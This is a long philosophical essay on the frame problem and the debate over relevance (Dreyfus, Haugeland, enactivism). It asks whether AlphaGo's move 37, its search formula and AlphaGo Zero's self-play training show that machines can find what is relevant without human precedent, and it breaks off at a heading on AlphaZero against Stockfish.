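# Superhuman Go and Chess Play as Evidence about Relevance beyond Human Precedent

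## What the games are supposed to show about relevance

Chess and Go are two-player board games with fixed rules, no hidden information and no element of chance. Computer programs now play both far better than any human. Some of these programs, above all Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors, found strong moves and plans that experts had overlooked or dismissed for centuries, and human players later adopted some of them.

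Superhuman play in Go and chess interests philosophers because of an older dispute about relevance. A feature, move or fact is relevant if it bears on what to do now, and everything else can safely be ignored. One side of the dispute holds that machines have no sense of relevance except what they take from people. If so, a machine should be unable to tell what is relevant where people have given it no guidance. Superhuman play looks like a counterexample, but whether it is one depends on what the programs take from people.

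### The frame problem

The general difficulty, known as the frame problem, is how a system can pick out what is relevant without first checking everything that might be. The name comes from a narrower puzzle in logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, researchers who wrote down in logic what each action changes found that they also had to write down what it leaves unchanged, such as that painting a box does not move it. With M actions and N properties, that comes to almost M × N extra statements. Logicians have more or less solved this puzzle, but the philosophers' wider version is still open.

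The encyclopedia's own example is a robot that makes tea and keeps a large store of facts about its surroundings. When it lifts a cup out of the cupboard, it needs to update the cup's location, but not the room temperature or the teapot's location. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot would never finish making the tea if it checked every stored fact after each movement. Updating only the facts about the cup and the cupboard would be quick, but the robot would then be wrong about where the spoon is.

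The obvious remedy, considering only the relevant facts, is hard to apply because which facts are relevant depends on the job. The fact that the robot can now fill the cup matters for making tea, while the patch of bare shelf where the cup stood matters for cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could add a rule that lists the relevant facts for each kind of job, but the robot would then have to recognise which job it is doing from features that are themselves relevant only in some wider setting, so each rule would require another.

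This version of the problem assumes a machine that stores its knowledge as sentences. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, do not store knowledge this way, and philosophers disagree about whether the problem applies to them.

### Bodies, needs and the chess master

People do not seem to sort through facts the way the robot does. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, based a critique of the whole field of artificial intelligence on that observation in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). One of his main examples is betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age and past results, but then reads in the newspaper that the jockey's mother died yesterday and bets against the form. Nobody had classified that fact as relevant to horse racing. A machine could store it along with the news that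 the jockey's second cousin has been elected dogcatcher, but it would have to work out the likely consequences of both facts before it could dismiss either.

Dreyfus, drawing partly on the philosopher Charles Taylor, explains that the bettor wants to pick a winner and knows from life what it is to strain for something and fail. Already having that concern means seeing the situation in a way that makes its dangers stand out, so the bettor has no separate task of selecting facts. Dreyfus traces such concerns to a body with needs and a culture that shapes those needs.

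Dreyfus considered and rejected the reply that a machine can have concerns too if a programmer gives it a list of objectives and a number for how much each matters. He quoted the engineer Satosi Watanabe, who wrote that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". On Dreyfus's account, a person's interest in a goal constantly shapes what they notice, whereas a machine's list of objectives is separate from the situation, and the program checks it at set intervals to measure progress. Human needs also cannot be fully listed in advance, he thought, because people often find out what they needed only when they get it. This account fits the programs of 1972 well, but it is much less clear how well it fits a network whose every connection has been tuned by winning and losing.

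Dreyfus used chess as his test case for the difference between seeing and calculating. Richard Greenblatt's MacHack, the best-known chess program of the time, had beaten Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur. In one difficult tournament position it went through 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes, while a human player can consider 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus called the program's method "counting out". Human players count out as well, he argued, but only after they have "zeroed in" on a part of the board that looks promising or dangerous. He pointed to a player's spoken commentary that opens with the player noticing an undefended rook and doesn't describe any search for undefended pieces. The rest of the board, at the edge of the player's attention, seems to have drawn the player's eye to the rook. He also cited the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who showed positions to players for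 three to seven seconds. A grandmaster could reproduce them perfectly, and weaker players did markedly worse.

This was a poor guide to the future of chess programs. Dreyfus thought MacHack had reached its ceiling and that its stagnation was to be expected of digital computers, though he allowed that how far such methods could go in chess was an empirical question. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won largely by counting out on an enormous scale, and people supplied its opening moves and much of its way of judging positions. The result left Dreyfus's philosophical point largely unaffected, because a program can win by examining millions of positions without being able to pick out the few worth examining.

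"Zeroing in" is ambiguous, a weakness that an early review of the book in The New York Review of Books identified. It can mean the ability to arrange a problem so that the useful parts stand out. That is hard to tell apart from the ability to solve the problem efficiently, so denying it to machines only repeats the claim that they cannot solve such problems. The phrase can also mean an experience, the feeling of the position taking shape. A machine may well lack that feeling, but nobody has shown that it needs it. The games can test only the ability, because a record of play does not show whether the player experiences anything in finding a move.

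### Caring, and staying alive

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, whom Dreyfus thanked for comments on his book, emphasized caring. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on Haugeland's essay *Understanding natural language* (1979), gives his conclusion as "computers don't give a damn". One of his examples is a story about a woman whose frightened pet rat runs up her trouser leg, so that she has to let down her jeans in public, "very sheepishly", to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", with meanings closer to simple, stupid or bashful. To choose the right one, a translator must see that the incident is embarrassing. On Haugeland's view, only a being with a sense of itself that events can hurt knows embarrassment in the relevant way.

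In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland extended the thought to science. He argued that someone who did not care whether theory and observation agree could not be a scientist, and that a scientist must sometimes be ready to give up the whole theory. He also argued that people can refuse a rule, whereas a computer cannot refuse whichever program has the highest priority. This would mean that a Go program cannot decide that winning is not worth the trouble. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), an article in *Continental Philosophy Review*, defends the position in reply to current debates about large language models, arguing that giving a damn is a condition of understanding anything at all.

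Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity of living things, root mattering in something more basic than a sense of self. A living thing survives only by constant exchange with its surroundings. That is why sugar matters to a bacterium, though the bacterium has no thoughts about sugar. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann have used this view to argue against the claims people make for language models. According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, they base cognition on embodiment, participation and precariousness (being able to cease to exist). A Go program is not precarious in this sense. It has no stakes, meaning nothing to gain or lose for itself, and it is no worse off after a defeat.

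Dreyfus, Haugeland and the enactivists disagree about whether a being needs a human body and culture, a self, or only a metabolism before things can matter to it. But they agree that relevance presupposes significance, and that significance begins with beings that have stakes. Something has significance if it matters at all, by some standard or to someone.

### The argument from precedent

From these materials one can build an argument that makes a prediction about machines:

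1. To act well, a system has to pick out what is relevant from far more than it could ever check.
2. Nothing is relevant unless something is significant.
3. Things are significant, in the first place, only to beings with stakes.
4. Machines have no stakes.
5. So whatever sense of relevance a machine shows, it has from people.
6. So that sense should fail where people have set no example.

None of the philosophers above puts the argument in quite this form. The closest published version of the last two steps is in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which Hubert Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart when neural networks were coming back into fashion. A network learns from examples and must then treat new cases in the same way as old ones of the same type, which requires some standard for what counts as the same type. Number puzzles of the "continue this sequence" kind always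 have more than one possible answer, and people agree on one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network lacks this sense, so its designer limits the possible generalisations beforehand, and the network then shows the intelligence that the designer built in for that setting. The brothers argued that a network would need human needs and emotions and a body that can be harmed to learn for itself what people find appropriate.

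This is more cautious than the argument in six steps. Dreyfus and Dreyfus set aside "toy problems", where there is no doubt about what a reasonable generalisation is, and a defender could count board games among them. They were also writing about what it takes to share the human sense of what is appropriate. A program that plays superb moves no human would have considered does not share that sense, so it does not refute them. The games can test only the bolder prediction in the argument's last step.

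The argument is weakest between its last two steps, because "has it from people" can mean two things. A machine may take over human precedent, meaning recorded examples of what people have treated as important, or a given goal, meaning a standard of success that people set from outside, such as the rule that determines who has won. Either way, its significance is borrowed, since it exists only because people supplied it. Haugeland made a similar distinction about meaning, which he called derivative when something that already has meaning confers it on something else. But precedent and a given goal have very different effects when a machine meets something new, as Go and chess show.

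### What people supply in Go and chess

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, which the opponent captures and removes by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players aim to surround empty points, called territory. Whoever has more of the board at the end wins, after White receives some points to compensate for moving second. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by a larger margin.

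Those are nearly all the rules, and they give a beginner almost no idea where to play. For that, beginners need expert advice. Experts recommend playing in the corners first, where the edges of the board help enclose territory, and following a joseki there, an established sequence of moves that players regard as fair to both sides. They also teach that a stone on the third line from the edge is good for taking territory along the side, while a stone on the fourth gives up some of that territory for influence over the centre. Pressing down on an opponent's stone from the fifth line early in the game was traditionally thought to give away too much at the side, which is partly why move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol startled those who watched it.

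The only way to win on the board in chess is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no legal move can parry. Yet players constantly count material, with a pawn worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. This scale comes from long experience of which trades tend to lead to wins, not from the rules. In a sacrifice, a player gives up material for something the scale does not measure, such as an open path to the king or more freedom for the remaining pieces. The return may come many moves later or never. For this reason, sacrifices gave early programmers trouble. Allen Newell, who worked on one of the first chess programs, suggested that the machine should look for queen sacrifices only rarely, as a random extra. Dreyfus replied that it should look for them in positions where a sacrifice would be relevant, which nobody could program it to do.

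In Go and chess, joseki, the third and fourth lines and the values of the pieces are human precedent, while checkmate and the count of territory are given goals. A program can learn from both by studying thousands of expert games and then playing to win. Its makers can instead withhold the expert games, give it the rules and the result of each game, and have it learn through self-play, using only games against itself.

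Self-play removes human precedent but keeps the goal of winning. If a program trained this way plays better than any human and rates highly some moves that no expert would have considered, then the prediction in its natural reading is false, at least for these games, because the program picked out what was relevant without human examples. This result doesn't count against the view that the machine borrowed its significance through the goal. That view gives no reason to expect failure in unfamiliar positions, since the rule about who has won applies to them just as it does to familiar ones. On that view, failure should be expected where the goal no longer applies.

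Go and chess are closed domains, in which rules fix all the possible situations, actions and results in advance. Dreyfus noted that the weight of the pieces can never matter in a game of chess, though it may well matter to someone who makes chess sets. He classed chess and Go together as activities that are formal but too complex to calculate to the end, and separated them from riddles, translation and daily life, where no rule limits what might turn out to be relevant. Crease (2019) similarly argues in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* that putting a frame around a situation turns it into an artificial world, which is useful for playing chess but does not help build a machine that can respond to every situation. This distinction is the basis for the objection that superhuman play depended mainly on the fixed rules.

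### What each kind of evidence could show

The record of a single game can show that a program gave weight to something experts disregarded and that the move held up, but not where that weighting came from. If the program also studied human games, the move may be a long extrapolation from them. Training a program without human games rules out that explanation, which makes it the most direct test of the argument from precedent, though it has no bearing on the goal.

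Neither kind of evidence settles whether a strong program picks out the relevant moves or only calculates very fast. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network to see whether it ranks a few moves highly before any calculation, and whether its internal activity contains anything like a general idea that applies across many positions. If it does, they can check whether the same idea appears in human games. Data on human players provide evidence from outside the network. When professionals adopt a machine's idea and play better with it without the machine's help, the idea cannot be one that only a computer has the calculating power to use. However, players also copy a strong opponent's habits without understanding them, which complicates the interpretation of these data.

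If a program that beats every professional overlooks a danger that an amateur would spot, its sense of relevance has gaps that its results had concealed. The failure does not by itself show that the program has no sense of relevance. As the review in The New York Review of Books argued early in the debate, there is no ground for expecting a machine's mistakes to be related to its successes in the way a human's are. It is more useful to ask where the gaps lie. For a program trained by self-play, they may lie in positions that seldom arose in its own games. The argument from precedent places them where human examples run out, but such a program never had any human examples.

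The only way to test how much a program's ability to pick out what is relevant depends on the goal it was given is to tamper with that goal. Researchers can change the rules after training, hide what counts as winning from the program, or remove the win condition, and then see how much of that ability is left.

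## Move 37: what one game record shows

In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles. Five months earlier it had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an account by Go teachers, Lee looked through those games, noticed mistakes in AlphaGo's play and was sure he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1. Move 37 of the second game, played on 10 March, has become the standard example of a program finding something important that experts had overlooked.

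### The fifth-line shoulder hit

Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge to stake out territory on that side, and AlphaGo, playing black, replied with a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, usually to press the enemy down towards the edge. The player under pressure normally extends along the edge and keeps the territory underneath. That territory is two rows deep under a stone on the third line and three rows deep under a stone on the fourth, which is why players were traditionally advised against pressing from the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results in machine learning, quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, as saying that players learn from a very young age that a shoulder hit belongs on the third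 or fourth line.

Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, was commentating in English and suspected that someone had relayed the move wrongly. He had expected a stone three points further down the same line, where it would have supported Black's position in the lower right. Regan, a computer scientist, described Redmond's reaction in a blog post the day after the game, *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), and admitted to a similar one. He thought the move looked like a beginner's because it let White wall off the whole right side. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues in DeepMind's London office, paused and then said he would not expect to see this in a human game. Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. A player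 on the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* mentioned comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but did not know whether it was this one.

Fan Hui, who had begun advising DeepMind after his own defeat, was more admiring. He told Wired reporter Cade Metz that it was not a human move, and that it was beautiful. Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before answering the move, while Regan puts it at more than 15 of the 95 minutes Lee had left.

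Lee did not wall off the right side. He felt that he had to defend further up the board, and in the closing phase Black pushed Lee's border on the right back by two lines. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post from the day of the game, connects the shoulder hit with AlphaGo's unusual move 15, a peep, which is a threat to cut two stones apart. Players usually save this peep for much later and never make it without first extending along the bottom. In Kierulf's view, move 37 made the peep work, and Black finished with ten points of territory there.

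The game lasted nearly five hours, and Lee resigned after 211 moves. The American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, but Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo's estimate had put it ahead from about the halfway point.

Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* quotes Lee on the move. He had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." His contrast between calculation and creativity is misleading, because AlphaGo found move 37 by calculating probabilities. Dean quotes a DeepMind engineer who, in a documentary about the match, called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program".

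### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee Sedol had the same basic design, with better networks, a better search and faster hardware.

AlphaGo's first component was a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an online Go server, adjusting its connections to raise the probability of the move the human had made. On games it had not trained on, its first choice matched the human's move 57 percent of the time. The description of the board given to the network also drew on human knowledge. Besides the positions of the stones, it included whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a zigzag chase that Go players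 learn to work out in advance.

The team then copied the network and improved the copy through self-play. The copy played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each one the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in over 80 percent of games. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move and the copy did not look ahead.

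The improved copy played another 30 million games against itself to provide data for the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The team took only one position from each game because a value network trained on complete human games had memorised the results instead of learning to judge new positions.

During a game AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. It ran many simulations from the current position. Each followed a line of play until it reached a position the search had not yet evaluated, which AlphaGo then evaluated in two ways. The value network gave an estimate, and a much faster and cruder move predictor played the game out to the end to determine a winner. AlphaGo averaged the two results and used the average to update its estimate of every move along the line. When time was up, it played the move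 that the most simulations had started with.

To decide which moves were worth trying first, the search used the prior probability, the figure the policy network gave each move before any search. Silver and colleagues took these priors from the original network, which imitated people, because they had found that it worked better in this role than the stronger copy. This was presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy had concentrated on a single best one. Human precedent therefore determined where AlphaGo searched first, although much of its evaluation of the positions it reached came from self-play.

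### What "one in 10,000" measured

The best-known fact about move 37 is that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. David Silver found the figure when he looked into the program's calculations, and Cade Metz reported his account in Wired a few days after the game. Regan had heard the same figure, as 0.0001, in the discussion of the move that opened the broadcast of the third game. The figure is the prior from the imitating network, as Dean explains, so it estimates how likely a strong human player was to choose that point.

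Retellings of move 37 often omit that the one in 10,000 figure was the chance of a human playing it. Google DeepMind's page says the move had a one in 10,000 chance "of being used", which sounds as if AlphaGo itself had been unlikely to play it. Move 37 had the most visits by the end of the search, and AlphaGo's rule was to play the most-visited move.

The figure is also less remarkable than it sounds. After 36 moves, more than 300 points on the board are still empty, and strong players would never consider most of them. In any position, many legal moves must have tiny priors, and nearly all of those low priors are justified. Move 37 was unusual because the search ended up preferring it.

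### How a search can reach a move with a tiny prior

At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest score, according to this rule:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest of the formula is a bonus that encourages exploration. P is the move's prior probability, N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and was 5 in the version that played Fan Hui.

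Suppose the favourite move has a prior of 0.3 and receives 60 percent of all visits. Another move has a prior of 0.0001, and the search has not tried it yet. After 100 total visits, the favourite's bonus is 5 × 0.3 × 10 / 61, or about 0.25, and the untried move's is 5 × 0.0001 × 10 / 1, or 0.005. The table shows these results alongside the same calculation for 100,000 visits.

| Total visits | Visits to the favourite | Bonus of the favourite | Bonus of the untried move |
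|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.008 | 0.16 |

The favourite's bonus shrinks because its own visits are in the denominator, while the untried move's bonus grows with the square root of total visits. By 100,000 visits, the untried move's bonus is larger by about 0.15. If the search assigns an untried move a Q of 0, meaning even chances, it will select that move once the favourite's Q is below 0.15, which corresponds to a winning chance of 57.5 percent.

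The first visit to a new move halves its bonus, so after a poor result the search would not return to it for a long time. After a good result, the move's Q is high, the search returns to it, and the prior matters less with each further visit. AlphaGo plays the most visited move, so the new move must still overtake the favourite's 60,000 visits. It helped that AlphaGo kept searching if the most visited move was not the one with the highest Q.

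These numbers are illustrative, except for the constant and the prior of 0.0001, which come from AlphaGo. The published program also rescaled its priors and ran many simulations in parallel, which this example leaves out. But the totals are realistic, because AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second.

Something still had to give move 37 a high Q. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable*, argues that the value network, and therefore self-play, must have done so, because the fast playouts imitated human moves. This conclusion is plausible but does not quite follow. The playouts made up half of every evaluation, and a playout ends with a score under the rules of Go. If Black tends to win after a strange move when both sides continue in a roughly human way, the playouts will raise that move's Q too.

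Bailey's argument that the move was not inevitable is stronger. Training involved chance at several points, and a second AlphaGo might never have come across moves of this kind in its own games, so its value network would not have learned what they were worth. Bailey also wonders whether the search was sure to try every legal move at least once. Under the selection rule, an untried move's bonus grows without limit, so the search would eventually try it if it ran forever, but might not within a few minutes.

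### Was it new, and was it good?

Nobody had played the move in that exact position before, but that is true of almost any move 37, because games of Go soon diverge. The more interesting claim is that people did not know the idea. Silver calls it something "humans had not known about", and Go Magic writes that no professional would have chosen the move and no textbook suggested it. Neither supports this with a search of old game records. The reactions in Seoul and London show only that the move went against habit and teaching.

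The probability cannot settle whether people had played such a move before, because the policy network gives every legal move at least some probability, including moves that never occurred in its training games. If the figure of one in 10,000 is accurate, people do occasionally play such a move. They would have played it about 16 times if each of the 160,000 training games had offered one comparable opportunity. Earlier fifth-line shoulder hits by human players would therefore not be surprising. Such examples would refute the claim that the idea was unknown, but experts could still have undervalued it.

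AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives better evidence that the move was good. It reports an analysis by KataGo, a program of superhuman strength that learned by self-play. KataGo would have exchanged one move and its reply first, then played the same shoulder hit. Its methods are close to AlphaGo's, so the two might share a bias, but KataGo was not built from AlphaGo's networks and is a much stronger player. Its choice does not show, however, that the move was far better than the quieter one Redmond had expected.

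Sources disagree about whether move 37 decided the game. Silver says that it "ended up winning the game", and Google DeepMind calls it pivotal. Regan disagreed at the time, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. According to a poster on *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a 9-dan professional who commentated for the American Go Association thought Lee had made almost no mistakes. These judgements are hard to reconcile, since a player who takes the lead and then makes no mistakes does not lose. Regan saw this problem and asked who besides AlphaGo could check the human commentators' opinions.

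The game also continued for 174 moves after move 37. Lee played the last quarter of it with one minute for each move and seemed to stumble for lack of time. Move 37 may have contributed by using up so many of his minutes, and Regan compares its effect on Lee to the blow Kasparov suffered against Deep Blue. A move can win a game in this way without being especially good, so the result is weak evidence of its quality.

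### Lee's move 78

The fourth game, on 13 March, shows why. Lee had already lost the match. AlphaGo, again with Black, had built a large sphere of influence at the top of the board and was leading by roughly ten points. With move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in an area that looked sealed. The move exposed several weaknesses in Black's position at once. AlphaGo answered badly, then made another mistake, and Lee won.

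Google DeepMind gives this move the same probability as move 37, one in 10,000. Silver cancelled his plans for the next day so the team could look for a fault in the program, but they found none. IT Brew (2025) quotes team member Ioannis Antonoglou as saying that the bug was Lee's move. AlphaGo won the fifth game two days later, though Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* describes the game as close until the end.

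The selection rule suggests how AlphaGo could have missed the wedge. To avoid it, AlphaGo had to consider Lee's reply while choosing its own earlier moves, and positions further ahead in a search receive far fewer visits than the current one. In a position with only 100 visits, a move with a prior of 0.0001 has almost no chance of being tried, as the table shows. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo kept playing badly after Lee had played the wedge, when it could search from the new position.

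According to Go Magic, stronger programs have since shown that Lee's wedge at move 78 should not have worked, because Black was still comfortably ahead and needed only to answer correctly. Moves 37 and 78 both startled experts, and each player won the game in which he made his move, but later analysis supports only move 37. Lee had still found real weaknesses in Black's position, which required an exact answer that AlphaGo did not find.

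The imitating network gave move 37 a probability of one in 10,000, but it was estimating what strong players usually do, not what a person can find. Lee found move 78, which the network rated as equally improbable. The low probability of move 37 is therefore no evidence that it was beyond human players.

### How much one famous move can prove

People remember move 37 because it was startling and the program won. AlphaGo made more than 500 moves in the match, and some of its other strange ones, such as those that followed Lee's wedge, were mistakes. Measuring how reliably AlphaGo found moves that experts had undervalued would require collecting every move to which the policy network gave a very low prior, whether or not it turned out well, and checking them all with a stronger program. One success picked out afterwards cannot give a success rate. Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, nevertheless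 writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that with this "single creative play" AlphaGo signalled that the techniques for tackling real scientific problems had arrived, which is a large claim to base on one move.

Move 37 is enough to refute the claim that a program can give weight only to what human examples support, because that claim allows no exceptions. Based on the human examples alone, other moves looked better, but AlphaGo chose move 37 on the basis of its search.

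Move 37 does much less to weaken the argument from precedent, which traces a machine's sense of relevance to people, because almost every part of AlphaGo drew on human games. Its policy network and fast playouts imitated human moves. The self-play network started as a copy of the policy network, and the value network learned from the self-play network's games. Move 37 may therefore be a long extrapolation from human games.

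Move 37 is also an awkward example of what Dreyfus called zeroing in, the ability to pick out the promising part of the board before calculating. AlphaGo's policy network did that job, and it rated this move as hardly worth considering. The search found the move by trying out continuations, which is closer to counting out. But the search relied on the value network to judge many of the positions it reached, and that network evaluates a position without looking ahead. If AlphaGo had a sense of what mattered on the right side of the board, it probably lay in how it evaluated positions rather than in how it proposed moves. The following year, DeepMind tested whether that ability depended on human games by training AlphaGo Zero without any.

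## Learning without human games: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random connections and learned without human games. Its makers also removed most of the other Go expertise built into AlphaGo. The network received only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was, with no hints about ladders. A single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer played games out to the end.

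### The self-play loop

Training repeated the following steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, using the latest network. The share of visits that each move receives is a new set of move probabilities, called π, which is usually much better than the network's own.
2. For the first 30 moves of the game, the program picks a move at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.
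3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position in it gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. Its move probabilities, p, come closer to π, and its estimate of the result, v, comes closer to z.
5. At regular intervals, the adjusted network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

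In the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, the search could take a long time to first visit a move with a prior of 0.0001. AlphaGo Zero's training reduced this problem by mixing random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. The noise falls mostly on a handful of moves, so it can raise a move's prior from almost zero to 1% or more. The search can still reject such a move, but usually only after trying it.

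Step 4 works by reducing a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If v is 0.6, which corresponds to an 80 percent chance of winning, the penalty is 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a loss. Over many similar positions, the average penalty is lowest when v equals the average result.

The term −π·log p penalises the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search visited often. It multiplies each move's share of the visits by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If the search gave one move 70 percent of its visits and another 30 percent, while the network gave them probabilities of 10 and 60 percent, the penalty is 1.77. If the network's probabilities change to 70 and 30 percent, the penalty falls to its minimum of 0.61.

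The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's adjustable numbers, θ, multiplied by a small constant c, here 0.0001. It is unrelated to Go and discourages extreme values of θ, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games.

The formula does not refer to human moves. The network learns its move probabilities from the search, which relies on the network's estimates, and it learns those estimates from the results of games. At the start both sides play at random, so the only information is which side won.

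### The same network with and without human games

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

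These scores show how strong AlphaGo Zero was, but they do not isolate the effect of leaving out human games, because the programs also differed in other ways:

| Opponent | How the opponent learned | Other differences | Result for AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version that beat Lee | Human games, then self-play | Older network design, Go-specific inputs, playouts | Won 100–0 |
| Human-trained network | Human games only | None in the network's design | Stronger within 24 hours |
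| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Go-specific inputs, playouts | Won 89–11 |

The newer network design alone made the program much stronger. Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same set of games and measured their strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means scoring about 75 percent. A more modern type of network added over 600 points, and using one network both to choose moves and to evaluate positions added roughly another 600. Much of the 100–0 result may therefore have come from better engineering.

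For comparison, the team trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves, using the online server games that AlphaGo had studied. On professional games that neither network had trained on, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of its training.

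Although the self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, it was better at predicting who would win from the positions they reached. Its error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.25 for calling every game even. These figures come from the paper's table of results, but its main text states the opposite.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play", but the figures only partly support this. A network that had never seen a human game still chose the professional's move about half the time, and the larger network did so slightly more often, at 51.3 percent, after 40 days of training.

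The comparison also has limits. The human-trained network learned from amateurs' games and never practised against itself. Its training gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight, to stop it from memorising them, and this may have weakened its judgement of positions. The experiment shows that AlphaGo Zero did not need human games and that this way of copying them produced a weaker player, but not that human games do harm. AlphaGo Master is the closest test of this, since it started from human games and then trained by the same self-play method, but its Go-specific inputs and playouts may also have weakened it.

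AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples and played better than any human, so the prediction that follows from the argument from precedent is false, at least in Go.

AlphaGo Zero's network could pick out good moves without any search, contrary to a possible defense that the program only counted out possibilities very well. When the team tested the network alone, having it play the move with the highest probability, its rating was 3,055. That was only 89 points below the full AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. A gap of that size means an expected score of about 37 percent against that version. Search still added a great deal, raising AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185. In Dreyfus's terms, the network's zeroing in came from counting out, because training had compressed the results of millions of searches into it.

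### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and when

Three hours into the three-day run, both sides concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, the games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups were safe. A game from 70 hours, which White won by half a point, had several battles and a complicated ko. A ko is a fight in which the players keep recapturing a single stone.

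AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences of Go. Silver and colleagues list five that are common in professional play and appeared during training. A sequence could first appear by accident, so how often the program played it is better evidence of rediscovery. After 10 hours of training, the program's most frequent corner sequence was weak. At 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, common among professionals, in which a player places a stone deep in a corner that the opponent already occupies. The program later switched to a variation of this joseki that Silver and colleagues describe as previously unknown.

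AlphaGo Zero could rediscover human joseki because joseki record what has tended to work for people trying to win, and the program was trained to win the same game. Human precedent was therefore partly recoverable from the rules and the results. The program abandoned a human joseki when another sequence did better in its own games, regardless of tradition. This does not prove that the abandoned joseki was bad, since the program played only against itself.

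A ladder in Go is a zigzag chase whose success can depend on one stone near the opposite corner. People learn ladders among their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, after it had become good at subtler parts of the game.

Silver and colleagues do not explain the delay. One likely reason is that each layer of the network combines only neighbouring points, which makes it hard for the network to connect a chase in one corner with a stone in another. The search also has to follow a long line of forced moves before it reaches the result. A teacher avoids both problems by explaining the pattern and telling the student to check what lies in its path.

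Teachers start with what is easy to explain and what players would do badly without knowing. A program that learns from results learns whatever most affects who wins its current games, if its network can detect it. The program may therefore take a long time to learn something people find obvious if it rarely comes up in those games or depends on distant parts of the board.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

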